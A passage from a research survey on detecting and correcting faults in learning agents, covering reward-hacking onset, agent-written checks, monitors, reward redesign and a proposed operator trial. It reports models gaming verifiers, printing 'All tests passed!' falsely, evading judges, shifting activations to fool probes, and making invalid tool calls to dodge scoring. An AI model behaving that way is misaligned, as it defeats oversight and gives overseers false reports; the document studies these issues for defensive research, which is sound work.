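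The researchers fitted these rules to ten runs of a model with 0.6 billion parameters, then predicted the onset for eight new training setups of a model with 4 billion. The predicted median onset was off by 11.3% on average. When they instead used five real runs of each setup to predict the median of five others, the error was 23.5%. The onset evidently varies a lot by chance, even when the model, data and settings stay the same. A test with one run per condition, like CHERRL's, is therefore weak evidence of how long the next run would take.

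How often a model hacked before training also poorly predicted when hacking would become dominant. The training setup made a large difference. Moving from easy problems to hard ones made hacking worse, and allowing more attempts per problem made it start earlier. Deng and colleagues used the simulator to choose a better order for the same problems, which let them train for 96.6% longer before hacking set in.

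This is useful to a team that plans many similar runs. It would be harder to apply to the support agent, because SimHack needs earlier runs on the same set of prompts, and customers keep bringing new problems. It also can't predict a kind of hack that nobody has thought to look for.

### Checks that agents write for themselves

Cao and colleagues, discussed earlier, tested fault detection in simulated deployment. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, wrote programs for five tasks and improved them until they scored well, and the programs then ran without it. For the formats tested here, the researchers had asked Codex to list what each rule in a program relied on and to write checks of those assumptions that ran at every step. They then changed things a program might depend on, such as the effect of an action or the meaning of a reply from another service. The reward stayed correct, so these tests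 cover only changes in the environment.

The study tested three detectors. The first was the programs' own checks. The second was a general monitor, which learned the normal ranges of simple statistics from 20 ordinary episodes and raised an alarm when they left those ranges. The third was an outcome rule, which raised an alarm when the number of successes fell below half of its normal average. A program counted as failing if a separate evaluator found that it kept less than half of its original score over ten episodes. A detector missed the failure if it raised an alarm in fewer than half of those episodes.

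| Task | Failures | Missed by own checks | Missed by general monitor | Missed by outcome rule | Working programs on which the general monitor raised an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seaquest, an arcade game | 168 | 52% | 5% | 7% | 69% |
| Kangaroo, an arcade game | 22 | 55% | 18% | 9% | 58% |
| Adjusting the number of servers | 25 | 64% | 0% | 8% | 52% |
| AppWorld, a daily report from several apps | 28 | 89% | 61% | not available | 40% |

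The last column covers programs that kept working after a change. The general monitor was good at noticing changes but couldn't tell harmful ones from harmless ones. In the first three tasks, it raised an alarm in at most 3% of episodes where nothing had changed. In the fifth task, a survival game called Craftax, it was useless because it raised an alarm on 68% of unchanged days, while the programs' own checks caught all eight failures.

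The outcome rule missed two of the eight Craftax failures, but in the first three tasks it did better than the programs' own checks and raised an alarm on at most 11% of the working programs. The comparison favours it, though, because its definition of trouble is almost the same as the study's definition of failure. The rule also works only when a program can detect whether it has succeeded. An AppWorld program can't check whether its report is correct, much like the support agent before the seven-day outcomes arrive.

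These percentages are less precise than they look. Five changes caused 187 of the 295 failures across all the Seaquest programs, including those without checks, and the 52% has a 95% interval of 32% to 71%. In AppWorld, the researchers chose their definition of failure after two earlier definitions produced too few cases. They then repeated the study with the same definition and 16 new programs, and the programs' own checks missed 95% of 112 failures.

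A formal alarm method doesn't guarantee a better result. A CUSUM on task progress missed 67% of all the Seaquest failures.

### Why the checks missed so many failures

In Seaquest, a submarine rescues divers. One program checked that the number of divers on board rose when the submarine touched a diver. The researchers then made the divers swim away from the submarine. It never touched one again, so the check had nothing to test. Steering, firing and oxygen worked as before, so the other checks passed. Rescues fell from 3.6 per episode to zero, but no check raised an alarm in ten episodes.

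To see whether such gaps in coverage explained the misses, Cao and colleagues added more statistics to the checks without changing the programs. When they added statistics that had responded to the change in other programs, the share of missed failures in Seaquest fell from 52% to 4%. When they added the same number of statistics that hadn't responded to it, the share was still 50%. Choosing the responsive statistics required knowing the change in advance, but adding 32 statistics picked at random also reduced the share to 4%. Adding only four random statistics reduced it to 40%.

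Making the existing checks more sensitive didn't solve the problem, because they sometimes also failed in normal play. Recording how often each check had anything to test was more useful. In the diver example, this number drops to zero. With alarms on unusual counts of both passed and failed tests, misses fell to 15%, and about 4% of unchanged episodes raised an alarm. The researchers chose these settings using the same data, but the rule also missed only 11% of failures in a new set of Seaquest programs.

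Simply asking for broad coverage produced too many false alarms. When the researchers told Codex to write monitors that recorded every kind of object and the range of every number, the monitors missed no failures but raised an alarm in 99.8% of unchanged episodes. Telling Codex to test the monitors on fresh normal episodes barely helped.

### When Codex knew what the checks were for

In another experiment, the researchers added one paragraph to the instructions. It told the model that the program would run alone in an environment that might change, and that only a failed check could call the model back to repair it. The table gives the share of failures that the checks of new programs missed:

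| Model that wrote the program | Task | Standard instructions | Purpose explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | Seaquest | 69% | 6% |
| Codex | AppWorld | 95% | 0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | AppWorld | 94% | 84% |
| Mistral-Medium-3.5 | AppWorld | 51% | 87% |
| gemma-4-31B | AppWorld | 86% | 100% |

The improvement for Codex was larger than the researchers had expected. They had predicted in writing that the checks would still miss at least 30% of failures in Seaquest and half of those in AppWorld.

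In Seaquest, all 16 of the new Codex programs checked that rescues kept happening within a time limit. None of the programs written under the standard instructions did, and without this check the new programs would have missed 70% of failures. In AppWorld, where success is not visible, Codex compared different ways of getting the same information. For example, a filtered search should return the same records as filtering the full list. The drawbacks were modest. The share of unchanged Seaquest episodes with an alarm rose from 6% to 10%, and the AppWorld programs became about three times as long.

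The three open models gained little or nothing. Mistral's 51% overstates its performance, because half of its standard programs raised an alarm every day whether or not anything had changed. Knowing why a check matters may have helped these models little because they were less able to work out what a failure looks like. In a separate test, Cao and colleagues showed each model unlabelled records of its own programs. Codex recognised the change on all 24 failing AppWorld days, but the open models did so on 62%, 50% and 10% of theirs.

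A progress check can also miss a wrong reward. If the support agent checked that thumbs-up clicks kept arriving, the check would pass even as the agent solved fewer and fewer problems. Codex's check worked because it measured rescues, which were what the researchers wanted.

### What a late alarm costs

When the researchers called Codex back without telling it what had changed, it repaired 69 of the 77 Seaquest failures that had raised no alarm, so the main difficulty was calling it in time. To measure the harm from delay, they combined recorded episodes into ten-day deployments in which the environment changed before day 4. The first alarm triggered the only repair session, and the repaired program took over the next day.

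| What called Codex in Seaquest | Value over ten days |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.35 |
| The program's own checks | 0.46 |
| The general monitor | 0.81 |
| A call on the day of the change | 0.86 |

A value of 1 means the program succeeded as much as it would have if nothing had changed. The three normal days contribute 0.30, so a program that nobody repaired achieved almost nothing afterwards. Adding a delay of one, two or three days after the general monitor's alarm lowered the value by 0.05, 0.14 and 0.21, respectively. Better repairs could not make up for poor detection, since even a perfect repair would have added only 0.01 when the program's own checks were used to detect faults.

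The program's own checks never raised an alarm in 22 of 61 deployments. In another 24, they raised a false alarm before the change, which used up the only repair session. If false alarms had carried no penalty, the value would have been 0.60 instead of 0.46.

The Seaquest replay covers only deployments in which the program failed, so the general monitor's alarms on harmless changes hardly count against it. The server task gives a fairer comparison because it includes deployments in which the program kept working. If each repair session were counted as the loss of one full day of success, the value would be 0.81 with the general monitor and 0.70 with the program's own checks. The general monitor would have the higher value until each session counted as a loss of 3.7 days of success.

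A language model reading the logs did worse. In the server task, Cao and colleagues gave GLM-5.2 summaries of normal days and of the deployment so far, and asked it each day whether the service had changed. In 57% of the failing deployments, it reported a change before one had happened. This setup was much simpler than the agent Wang and colleagues built, but the result shows why detectors that read logs need to be tested on healthy runs too.

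### A delay of 42 windows against 184

Hafez and colleagues report a direct comparison of delays, from the simulated running task mentioned in the previous section. They trained 21 agents, froze them, and then disturbed each one in eight ways, such as adding noise to its movements, pushing it or increasing gravity by 10%. Their main measure is

$$P=\frac{I(S,A;S')}{H(S)+H(A)+H(S')}$$

where $S$ is what the agent observes, $A$ is its action and $S'$ is what it observes next. $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and $I$ is the amount of information that $S$ and $A$ together give about $S'$. A change in $P$ suggests that the agent's actions no longer have their usual effects. Three related measures track how uncertain the outcome is given the action, how uncertain the action is given the outcome, and the difference between the two.

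The median delay was 42 observation windows when any of the four measures could raise the alarm, and 184 when the alarm was based on reward. A new window starts every 50 time steps, so these delays are about 2,100 and 9,200 steps.

Chance alarms affect these delays as well as the detection rates discussed earlier. If there were no disturbance and each measure varied independently according to a normal distribution, half of the first alarms from a single measure would come within about 205 readings of the start of a trial. With four measures, half would come within about 64. Chance alone could therefore produce a gap similar to the reported one.

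Some of the advantage is probably real. Each of the four measures on its own had a median delay of 67 to 75 windows, much shorter than expected by chance. A fairer comparison is therefore about 70 windows against 184. The study didn't include a test on separate undisturbed data, and this calculation is only a rough substitute for one.

The delays also say nothing about a wrong reward. The agents had stopped learning, and the disturbances affected their bodies, sensors and surroundings.

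### A check before the agent installs its own edit

An agent that revises its own program can check each edit before using it. *HarnessX* (2026), by the Darwin Agent Team, describes a system that does this for the prompts, tools, memory and control code around a language model. The system runs the agent on a batch of tasks, summarises what went wrong and plans improvements. It then writes candidate edits, passes them to a reviewing stage called the Critic, and installs only those that pass a fixed set of tests. This raised scores on five benchmarks by an average of 14.5 percentage points over up to 15 rounds.

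The reward is an automatic verifier's score, which an edit can raise by cheating. The team warns that an edit could write the benchmark's answers into a prompt, exploit the verifier's expected format, or add code that rewrites the agent's output to suit the verifier. It reports that its experiments confirmed that reward hacking is a real risk.

The fixed tests offer little protection against this. They reject an edit that causes a previously solved task to fail, but an edit that fools the verifier makes tasks appear solved. The main defence is the Critic, which compares the claimed effect of an edit with the records of what the agent did. But the same language model writes the edits and acts as the Critic, so it may miss problems in review that it missed when writing the edits.

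If the Critic catches a cheating edit, detection time is effectively zero because the edit never goes into use. If it misses one, the verifier's scores stay high, so nobody has a reason to look again. The useful measure is therefore the share of cheating edits the Critic misses, which can only be measured with planted edits and a second score that the verifier doesn't control.

### What each test counts as detection

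| Test | Setting | What went wrong | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Training | Wrong reward | Naming a step close to the onset, after the run |
| Deng and colleagues | Training | Wrong reward | Predicting the onset before the run |
| Cao and colleagues | Simulated deployment | Changed environment | An alarm in at least half of the failing episodes |
| Hafez and colleagues | Simulated deployment | Noise or changed physics | Any alarm after the disturbance |
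| *HarnessX* | Self-revision on benchmarks | Edits that exploit the verifier | Rejecting the edit before it is installed |

The same alarm can count as a success in one test and a mistake in another. Hafez and colleagues count any alarm after a disturbance as a detection, even if the agent performs as well as before, whereas Cao and colleagues would call that alarm needless. Under Hafez and colleagues' standard, the general monitor's alarms on harmless changes in Seaquest would have improved its score.

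The faults also differ in size. When failure is defined as losing half of the original score, the drop is large enough for an outcome rule to catch easily. The support agent's solved rate falls only from 0.44 to 0.40 as it gives everyone reply B, which would not count as a failure under that definition.

None of these tests measures how long it takes to notice that a deployed agent is learning from a wrong reward. The tests with a wrong reward took place during training or on benchmarks, and the tests in simulated deployment used programs or agents that stayed fixed until somebody repaired them. For the support agent, the best available figure is still the calculated delay of 11.6 days, which assumes a sudden drop and a survey that every customer answers.

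## Correcting what the agent has learned, and testing whether operators can

Once operators have confirmed a fault, they have to limit the harm, which takes minutes if they have prepared for it. They then have to undo what the agent has learned, which can take weeks. An agent can sometimes repair its own program, as Codex did when researchers called it back soon enough. But a person has to correct a wrong reward, because the agent uses that same reward to judge its repairs.

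### Six corrections, from quickest to most thorough

| Correction | Effect | Side effect |
|---|---|---|
| Stop updates | The agent learns nothing more from the fault | Useful learning stops too, and bad habits stay |
| Return to an earlier version | Removes everything learned since then | Good learning goes too, and old faults come back |
| Limit an option's probability | Reduces the harm from that option at once | The agent's beliefs stay wrong, so the fault returns when the limit goes |
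| Remove bad data and recompute | Removes what the agent learned from those data | Less data remains, and a careless choice of what to remove biases the rest |
| Change the reward | The agent learns to do something else | The new reward may also be wrong |
| Change the prior or discount old data | Operators' knowledge or recent data count for more | Beliefs become less certain, so the agent tries worse options more often |

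Stopping updates is easy to reverse, so it is a sensible first step while the cause is unclear. However, it doesn't improve an agent that has already gone wrong. If updates stopped after the first one, the support agent would keep giving 88% of customers reply B, which only reassures them. Logging should continue during the stop so that the agent can catch up later.

To return an agent to an earlier version, operators have to restore the posterior or weights, the code and the prompts together. They also have to block the update that caused the fault, or the next scheduled update will use the same observations and bring the fault back. If the agent is self-revising, the old program may not be able to read the notes that the newer one wrote. Until the earlier version is back, a quick fix such as OpenAI's change to GPT-4o's standing instructions can reduce the harm.

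Operators can return to a safe policy without losing the random choices that make the log useful. Agarwal and colleagues describe a rule in which the system picks an option at random with probability $\epsilon_0$ and otherwise follows a default policy, which operators can replace at any time. With $\epsilon_0=0.2$ and "always A" as the default, the support agent would give A to 90% of customers and still collect data on B from the other 10%.

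A cap on one option works similarly. Capping B at 50% would immediately raise the share of solved problems from 0.42 to 0.50. The selection records then need to store the capped probabilities.

Removing data takes more care. When a broken page lost the clicks on A, removing the 30 affected observations restored A's posterior to Beta(23,19). If the traces still show which 17 customers clicked, correcting the records is better and gives Beta(40,32). If the page had instead lost only some of the clicks, and the log showed 8 successes and 22 failures, removing just the failures would leave Beta(31,19) and make A look better than it is. Operators should remove all observations from the affected page and period, whatever the outcome.

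Operators should usually keep the accurate observations that the agent collected while its beliefs were wrong. If it gave B to too many customers, the outcomes still show how well B works. To make the same correction in a retrained model, operators have to restore the weights from before the first bad batch and repeat every later update without the bad data.

The last correction changes how much the agent relies on its existing counts. With a discount factor $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, an update with $k$ successes in $n$ observations becomes

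$$\alpha'=\lambda\alpha+k \qquad \beta'=\lambda\beta+n-k$$

In the earlier example where B's thumbs-up rate fell to 0.45, its posterior mean was still 0.57 after 100 more observations. If the agent had first cut its old counts to a fifth, the mean would have been 0.50, but A's posterior would also have become much wider. If the agent multiplies its counts by $\lambda$ at every update, with $n$ new observations each time, it never holds more than about $n/(1-\lambda)$ observations' worth of data, which is 1,000 for batches of 200 and $\lambda=0.8$.

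In a model without explicit counts, the learning rate plays a similar role. Many online learning algorithms reduce it over time, which makes them less sensitive to new data. Agarwal and colleagues reset the rate daily on the MSN home page and kept it constant on the website Complex.

### Choosing a correction by its cause

The choice depends mainly on whether the logged data are false, out of date, too few, or accurate measurements of the wrong thing.

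| Cause | First step | Repair | A tempting mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong reward | Limit the harmful option | Change the reward and recompute from the log | Discounting old data, since the new data have the same flaw |
| False or missing data | Stop updates | Correct or remove the records and recompute | Changing the reward to compensate |
| Changed environment | Keep updates running | Discount data from before the change | Returning to a version that learned from the old environment |
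| Too little data on an option | Raise its minimum probability | Let the data build up, or use a prior based on other evidence | Stopping updates |
| Bad edit to the agent's own program | Return to the previous version | Fix the edit and the feedback that prompted it | Keeping the edit because its test scores are high |

If the software itself is still failing, a fallback like those in the Oralytics trial can serve users in the meantime.

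A correction is also a change to a learning system, so it can have unintended effects. Ghosh and colleagues recommend testing algorithms before deployment in a digital twin, a simulation built from data on earlier users. Developers vary the assumptions they are least sure of, such as how strongly people respond, how much they differ, how fast they change and how much data goes missing. Operators could test a correction the same way. If it helps in only some of the simulations, they should release it to a random share of users first.

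### Recomputing the support agent's beliefs

The support agent has a wrong reward, so the table above recommends changing the reward to solved problems and recomputing. In the first batch, A solved 24 of 40 problems and B solved 64 of 160. Starting again from flat priors, the agent gets

$$A:\ \text{Beta}(1+24,\,1+16)=\text{Beta}(25,17) \qquad B:\ \text{Beta}(1+64,\,1+96)=\text{Beta}(65,97)$$

The means are 0.60 for A and 0.40 for B, and Thompson sampling chooses A about 99% of the time. The agent can learn this without giving any customer another bad reply, but only because the log included an outcome that the agent wasn't using. The calculation assumes that every customer answered the follow-up survey, and 40 choices of A are not much evidence. It would therefore be wise to keep a minimum probability of choosing B.

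It is easy to change the reward and forget the old counts. Suppose the operators switch to solved problems for future customers but leave the posteriors as they are, at Beta(23,19) for A and Beta(105,57) for B. B's mean starts at 0.65 because of past thumbs-up clicks. After $n$ more choices of B, of which 40% solve the problem, it equals A's old mean when

$$\frac{105+0.40\,n}{162+n}=\frac{23}{42}$$

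which gives $n\approx110$. Even then the agent would be about as likely to choose B as A. New data on A would raise A's mean and bring the crossing forward a little, but the outcomes take a week to arrive, and the agent keeps favouring B until they do.

The delay grows with the amount of old data. If B has $N$ observations with mean $m$, and its success rate under the new reward is $\theta$, its mean reaches a target $m^*$ after

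$$n=N\,\frac{m-m^*}{m^*-\theta}$$

more choices. With 1,000 old observations instead of 162, B would need about 680 more choices. The posterior would also mix clicks with solved problems, so its mean would not estimate either of them.

The next table compares the corrections for customers who arrive right after the first batch's outcomes come in. If the agent gives A to a share $a$ of them, the expected share of their problems that get solved is $0.40+0.20a$.

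| Correction | Customers who get A | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| None, or stopping updates | 12% | 0.42 |
| New reward for future customers only | 12% at first | 0.42 at first |
| Return to the first policy | 20% | 0.44 |
| Prior worth 20 customers per reply, with rates of 0.60 for A and 0.40 for B | 22% | 0.44 |
| Old counts cut to a fifth | 29% | 0.46 |
| Cap of 50% on B | 50% | 0.50 |
| New reward, all old counts deleted | 50% at first | 0.50 at first |
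| New reward, recomputed from the log | 99% | 0.60 |

Returning to the first policy helps little because it also gave most customers B. The prior and the discount help only temporarily because more thumbs-up data would push the agent back towards B. If nobody had recorded whether problems were solved, deleting the old counts would be better than keeping them, because the agent would at least start out undecided.

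### When the monitor becomes part of the reward

Operators who have built a good detector for an unwanted behaviour may want to use it in training, by penalising every output that it flags. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, tested how well this works. They trained Qwen3-4B, the small model from the CHERRL tests, on three tasks with a known loophole:

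- In a coding task, the model could replace the function that tested its solution with one of its own.
- In a medical chat, it earned half the full reward for agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis.
- When writing biographies, it could raise its score for detail by inventing facts.

Every setup was run ten times with different random seeds, so the results show how reliably each intervention works. All the evidence comes from training runs.

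The study used two kinds of monitor. A judge is a larger language model that reads the output. A probe is a small classifier that reads the trained model's internal activations. Either one could lower the reward for a flagged output or remove that output from training, which the researchers call screening.

| Intervention | Reward hacking | Performance or side effect |
|---|---|---|
| Standard penalty from a judge or probe, coding | Most runs still hacked | Far below a model trained without the loophole |
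| Probe trained on examples from three earlier coding runs | Suppressed, with none in repeats of those three runs | In new runs, the model learned to shift its activations |
| Heaviest penalty in proportion to the monitor's score, coding | Less hacking | 40% of runs degenerated into wrong answers |
| Screening with a probe, coding | Some runs still hacked | The model didn't learn to shift its activations |
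| Easier problems without a monitor, coding | 60% of runs hacked, compared with 100% on hard problems | Hacking began about 70 steps later on average |
| Improved judge, medical chat | Down 23.2 percentage points, to the level of a model trained without the loophole | No loss |
| Improved probe, medical chat | Down 22.4 points, to the same level | Down 1.2 points |
| Improved judge, biographies | Down 86.2 points, fully suppressed | Similar to the standard judge |
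| Improved probe, biographies | Down 9 points | Similar to the standard probe |

The improved versions flagged more outputs, used easier training problems, and used a more capable judge or, for the probe, screening. But for the biography probe, the easier problems and the screening made hacking slightly worse. The researchers conclude that no method fully removed reward hacking without affecting performance, although the improved judge in the medical chat came close.

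The standard monitors failed because the model learned to get past them. Hacked solutions with an explanation were more likely to get past the judge, and the share with an explanation after the code rose from 5% without the monitor to 29% with it. Some solutions printed "All tests passed!", which never happened in unmonitored runs. Against the probe, the model first used hacks that the probe had always missed. Later it also changed its activations so that the probe no longer detected hacks it would have caught before.

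A monitor whose mistakes followed no pattern did much better. To show this, Wong and colleagues took the correct labels and flipped 10% of them at random. A working solution earned 3 points, code that ran earned 0.5, and a flag cost 3. The model solved about 35% of problems honestly at the time when hacking usually broke out. The average rewards were therefore

$$\text{hacking: } 3.5-0.9\times3=0.8 \qquad \text{honest attempt: } 0.5+0.35\times3-0.1\times3=1.25$$

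An honest attempt had a higher expected reward, and the model had no pattern to exploit. By the same calculation, hacking has the higher expected reward once the monitor's accuracy falls below about 83%. In the first three runs, the judge's accuracy dropped by 43% during training. A monitor therefore needs to stay accurate while a model trains against it, and a test beforehand can't measure whether it will. Four judges scored about equally well before training, but the more capable ones lost less accuracy during it.

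A second judge is a poor check on the first. Three other judges that were not used in training lost 30% to 34% of their accuracy on the same runs. For the support agent, operators could add a classifier to the reward that flags replies without a fix, but they would then need to keep tracking whether problems are solved, which doesn't depend on a language model's rating of the text.

Screening may also teach an agent to avoid bad rewards by triggering the screen, a drawback this study was not designed to find. When Cursor discarded examples with invalid tool calls, Composer learned to make invalid calls to avoid being scored on tasks it would fail. An agent that can tell what triggers the screen could do the same. These results are also only a rough guide to large systems in use, because the study used a small model and simple, known loopholes.

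### Can people find what is wrong with a reward?

Most corrections for a wrong reward depend on somebody writing a better one, which is difficult even in a toy problem. Booth, Knox and colleagues, in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), asked 30 people with training in reinforcement learning to design a reward for a simulated creature on a small grid. The creature had to avoid hunger for as long as possible, but it could eat only when it wasn't thirsty, so it sometimes had to fetch water first. Participants chose a reward value for each of the four combinations of hungry or not hungry and thirsty or not thirsty. They also picked the learning algorithm and could train agents to test their choices.

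After an hour, 16 of the 30 participants submitted a reward that made an unintended policy the best one in at least some layouts. Most of the rewards worked when food and water were close together, but many failed when the two were far apart. One participant gave a small positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty, which made it best for the creature to drink forever. Participants spoke aloud as they worked, and 83% said something that suggested they were ranking how good each situation was. Only 30% mentioned that rewards add up over time.

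Trying more reward functions didn't reliably help participants choose a better one. Of 22 participants who had tried several and submitted one that worked in the easy layouts, 15 had passed over one that performed much better with at least one standard algorithm. In separate simulations with 5,196 reward functions, changing the learning rate or the weight on future rewards almost completely changed which functions worked best. Operators should therefore test a new reward function with the live agent's settings, and retest it if those settings change.

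Better information seems to help. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, used the same kind of grid world and asked 11 practitioners to choose the better of two rewards. All participants could watch 12 recorded episodes that a supposed expert had ranked. In some rounds they also got a score for how well each reward agreed with this ranking. If there are no ties, the score is

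$$\sigma=\frac{P-Q}{P+Q}$$

where $P$ is the number of pairs of episodes that the reward ranks the same way as the expert and $Q$ is the number that it ranks the opposite way. If staff compared 15 pairs of support conversations and a reward agreed with them on 12, it would score $(12-3)/15=0.6$.

Participants picked the better reward 65% of the time without the score, 93% with it, and 95% with the score and a chart of the rankings. The chart added very little accuracy, although most people liked that version best. The score was an unusually good hint because the researchers had generated the expert's ranking from the true measure of success, so participants saw each reward already compared with something close to an independent outcome. Getting such a ranking from a real expert takes time, which the study didn't count.

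A later experiment used a harder task and a ranking by a human expert. Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, asked 11 practitioners to set eight weights in a reward for landing a simulated spacecraft. For each of 15 pairs of episodes, everyone saw the reward their weights gave each episode and which one the expert preferred. Six people, chosen at random, also saw the agreement score. Agents trained on those six people's rewards reached the landing pad in 63% of attempts on average, compared with 20% for agents trained on the other five people's rewards. The researchers report the difference as statistically significant, but the standard errors were 18 and 20 percentage points, so its true size is very uncertain.

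Those who saw the score still changed their weights 44 times on average. Muslimani and colleagues therefore developed a method that automatically fits the reward to the expert's preferences. It matched or outperformed the usual method in three simulated control tasks. People no longer have to adjust weights, but someone still has to judge the episodes.

People may also be better at diagnosing an agent's faults when they can investigate its behaviour themselves. In *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025), participants looked for the event that triggered a fault in an agent. One group could describe a situation and watch clips of the agent in it, and was more successful than the group that watched a summary video. Six people in the first group changed their minds along the way, which improved four of their answers and made none worse. The summary-video group was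 less active, more frustrated and less confident.

Ordinary training charts may not show operators what an agent is doing. In *MyoInteract* (2026), people trained simulated users of computer interfaces and followed progress through success rates, loss curves, episode lengths and the components of the reward. They mostly found the training easy, but one asked for a way to link these measures to the agent's behaviour. The study didn't test whether participants could spot a fault.

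### Charts that people trust too much

A clear chart can make people more confident without helping them find what is wrong. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues gave 11 data scientists a model that predicted whether a person had a high income, and gave each of them one of two popular tools for showing which facts about a person influenced the predictions. They asked about six common problems, most of which they had planted in the data. For example, they had replaced the ages of some high earners with 38, the average age, as if someone had filled in missing values badly.

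On average, participants noticed 2.5 of the six problems. Only four of the 11 noticed the false ages, although the chart had an obvious spike at 38. One participant saw the spike and decided that it "makes sense". Yet on a scale of 1 to 7, participants rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 and that the explanations were reasonable at 5.0. Some trusted the tools because they were popular and public.

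The researchers then surveyed 197 people with experience of machine learning. About half saw charts with the labels rearranged so that the least important facts seemed the most important. This group had less confidence in the model but rated it no less ready for use, and few people in either group mentioned any suspicion. About two thirds of all respondents thought the model was ready.

Those models were fixed, whereas an operator of a learning agent has a harder job because a change in a chart may mean that the agent has learned something useful. If people can explain away a spike at age 38, they could just as easily explain away the support agent's smooth drift towards reassurance.

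### A trial with agents that are still learning

A brief search found no trial that tests operators on an agent that keeps learning while they watch it. Such a trial would be practical to run in a simulated support service. The researchers would assign each operator at random to one of three displays:

1. Reward curves only.
2. Reward curves and posterior charts, with selection probabilities, update sizes and observation counts.
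3. Everything in the second display, plus the share of problems still solved after seven days, for each reply.

Each simulated day would last a minute, with 100 customers a day and 40 days per run. Every operator would get the same training and then watch six runs in random order, without knowing how many contained a fault:

| Run | What happens | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong reward | The agent drifts towards the reply that solves fewer problems | Limit that reply, change the reward and recompute |
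| Useful drift | Same clicks and choices, but the favoured reply solves more problems | Do nothing |
| Lost clicks | A broken page loses the clicks for one reply | Stop updates, correct or remove the records and recompute |
| Changed environment | One reply stops working | Discount old data |
| Harmless change | Customers ask about a new product, and both replies work as before | Do nothing |
| Ordinary learning | Nothing unusual | Do nothing |

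The most important comparison is between the first two runs. They look identical on the first two displays, so an operator with either display can only guess which is which. The replies should have neutral names, such as X and Y, because an operator who knows that one of them only reassures people could guess correctly without any data. If operators with the second display correct the useful drift as often as the wrong reward, their charts have not helped them tell the two apart. The third display should help, but only after the first seven-day outcomes arrive.

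In the faulty runs, the fault would begin on a random day between day 5 and day 15. Operators could use any of the six corrections at any time, and the agent would go on learning from the result. They would have to name a cause before acting, so that the researchers could separate a correct diagnosis from a lucky choice. The main measures would be:

| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Detection | Share of faulty runs with a report after the onset, and the days from onset to report |
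| Diagnosis | Share of faulty runs in which the operator names the right cause |
| Correct action | Share of faulty runs in which the operator makes the planned repair, or another that works as well in the simulation |
| Needless action | Share of fault-free runs with any correction, plus corrections before the onset in faulty runs |
| Loss before correction | Extra unsolved problems between the onset and a working repair |

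To calculate the loss, the researchers would run the same simulation with an agent that has no fault. If $v_t$ is the chance that customer $t$'s problem stays solved with the real agent and $v^*_t$ is the chance with the faultless one, then

$$L=\sum_{t=\text{onset}}^{\text{repair}}(v^*_t-v_t)$$

If the faulty agent gives everyone B and the faultless one gives everyone A, the loss is 20 problems a day, so a repair five days earlier saves 100. The same calculation over a whole fault-free run measures the harm done by a needless correction, so an operator who rolls back the agent at every small fluctuation would not score well. Operators would also rate their confidence after each run, so the researchers could check whether better charts improve people's judgement or only their confidence.

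The proposed trial could copy useful features from two studies. In *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021), 14 robotics experts revised rewards for simulated driving over four rounds. The researchers scored the results on seven kinds of violation, such as collisions, that they had kept out of the reward. In *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025), developers could reset a failed run to an earlier message, edit it and continue, while the researchers recorded the kinds of edits developers made. Operators in the trial could similarly try a correction on a copy of the agent before changing the agent itself.

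The trial would need far more than 11 people. Suppose 40% of operators with the second display report the wrong reward, compared with 70% of those with the third. An 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level would require about 40 operators per display, or 120 in total. Each would watch for four hours, preferably over two sessions.

The trial would need a fourth group, shown reward curves and solved problems but no posterior charts, to test whether the charts help operators who can already see solved problems. Operators in any such trial would be more alert than usual because half of their runs contain a fault. A follow-up could plant a single fault in several weeks of ordinary monitoring, which would be slower and more expensive but much closer to operators' normal work.
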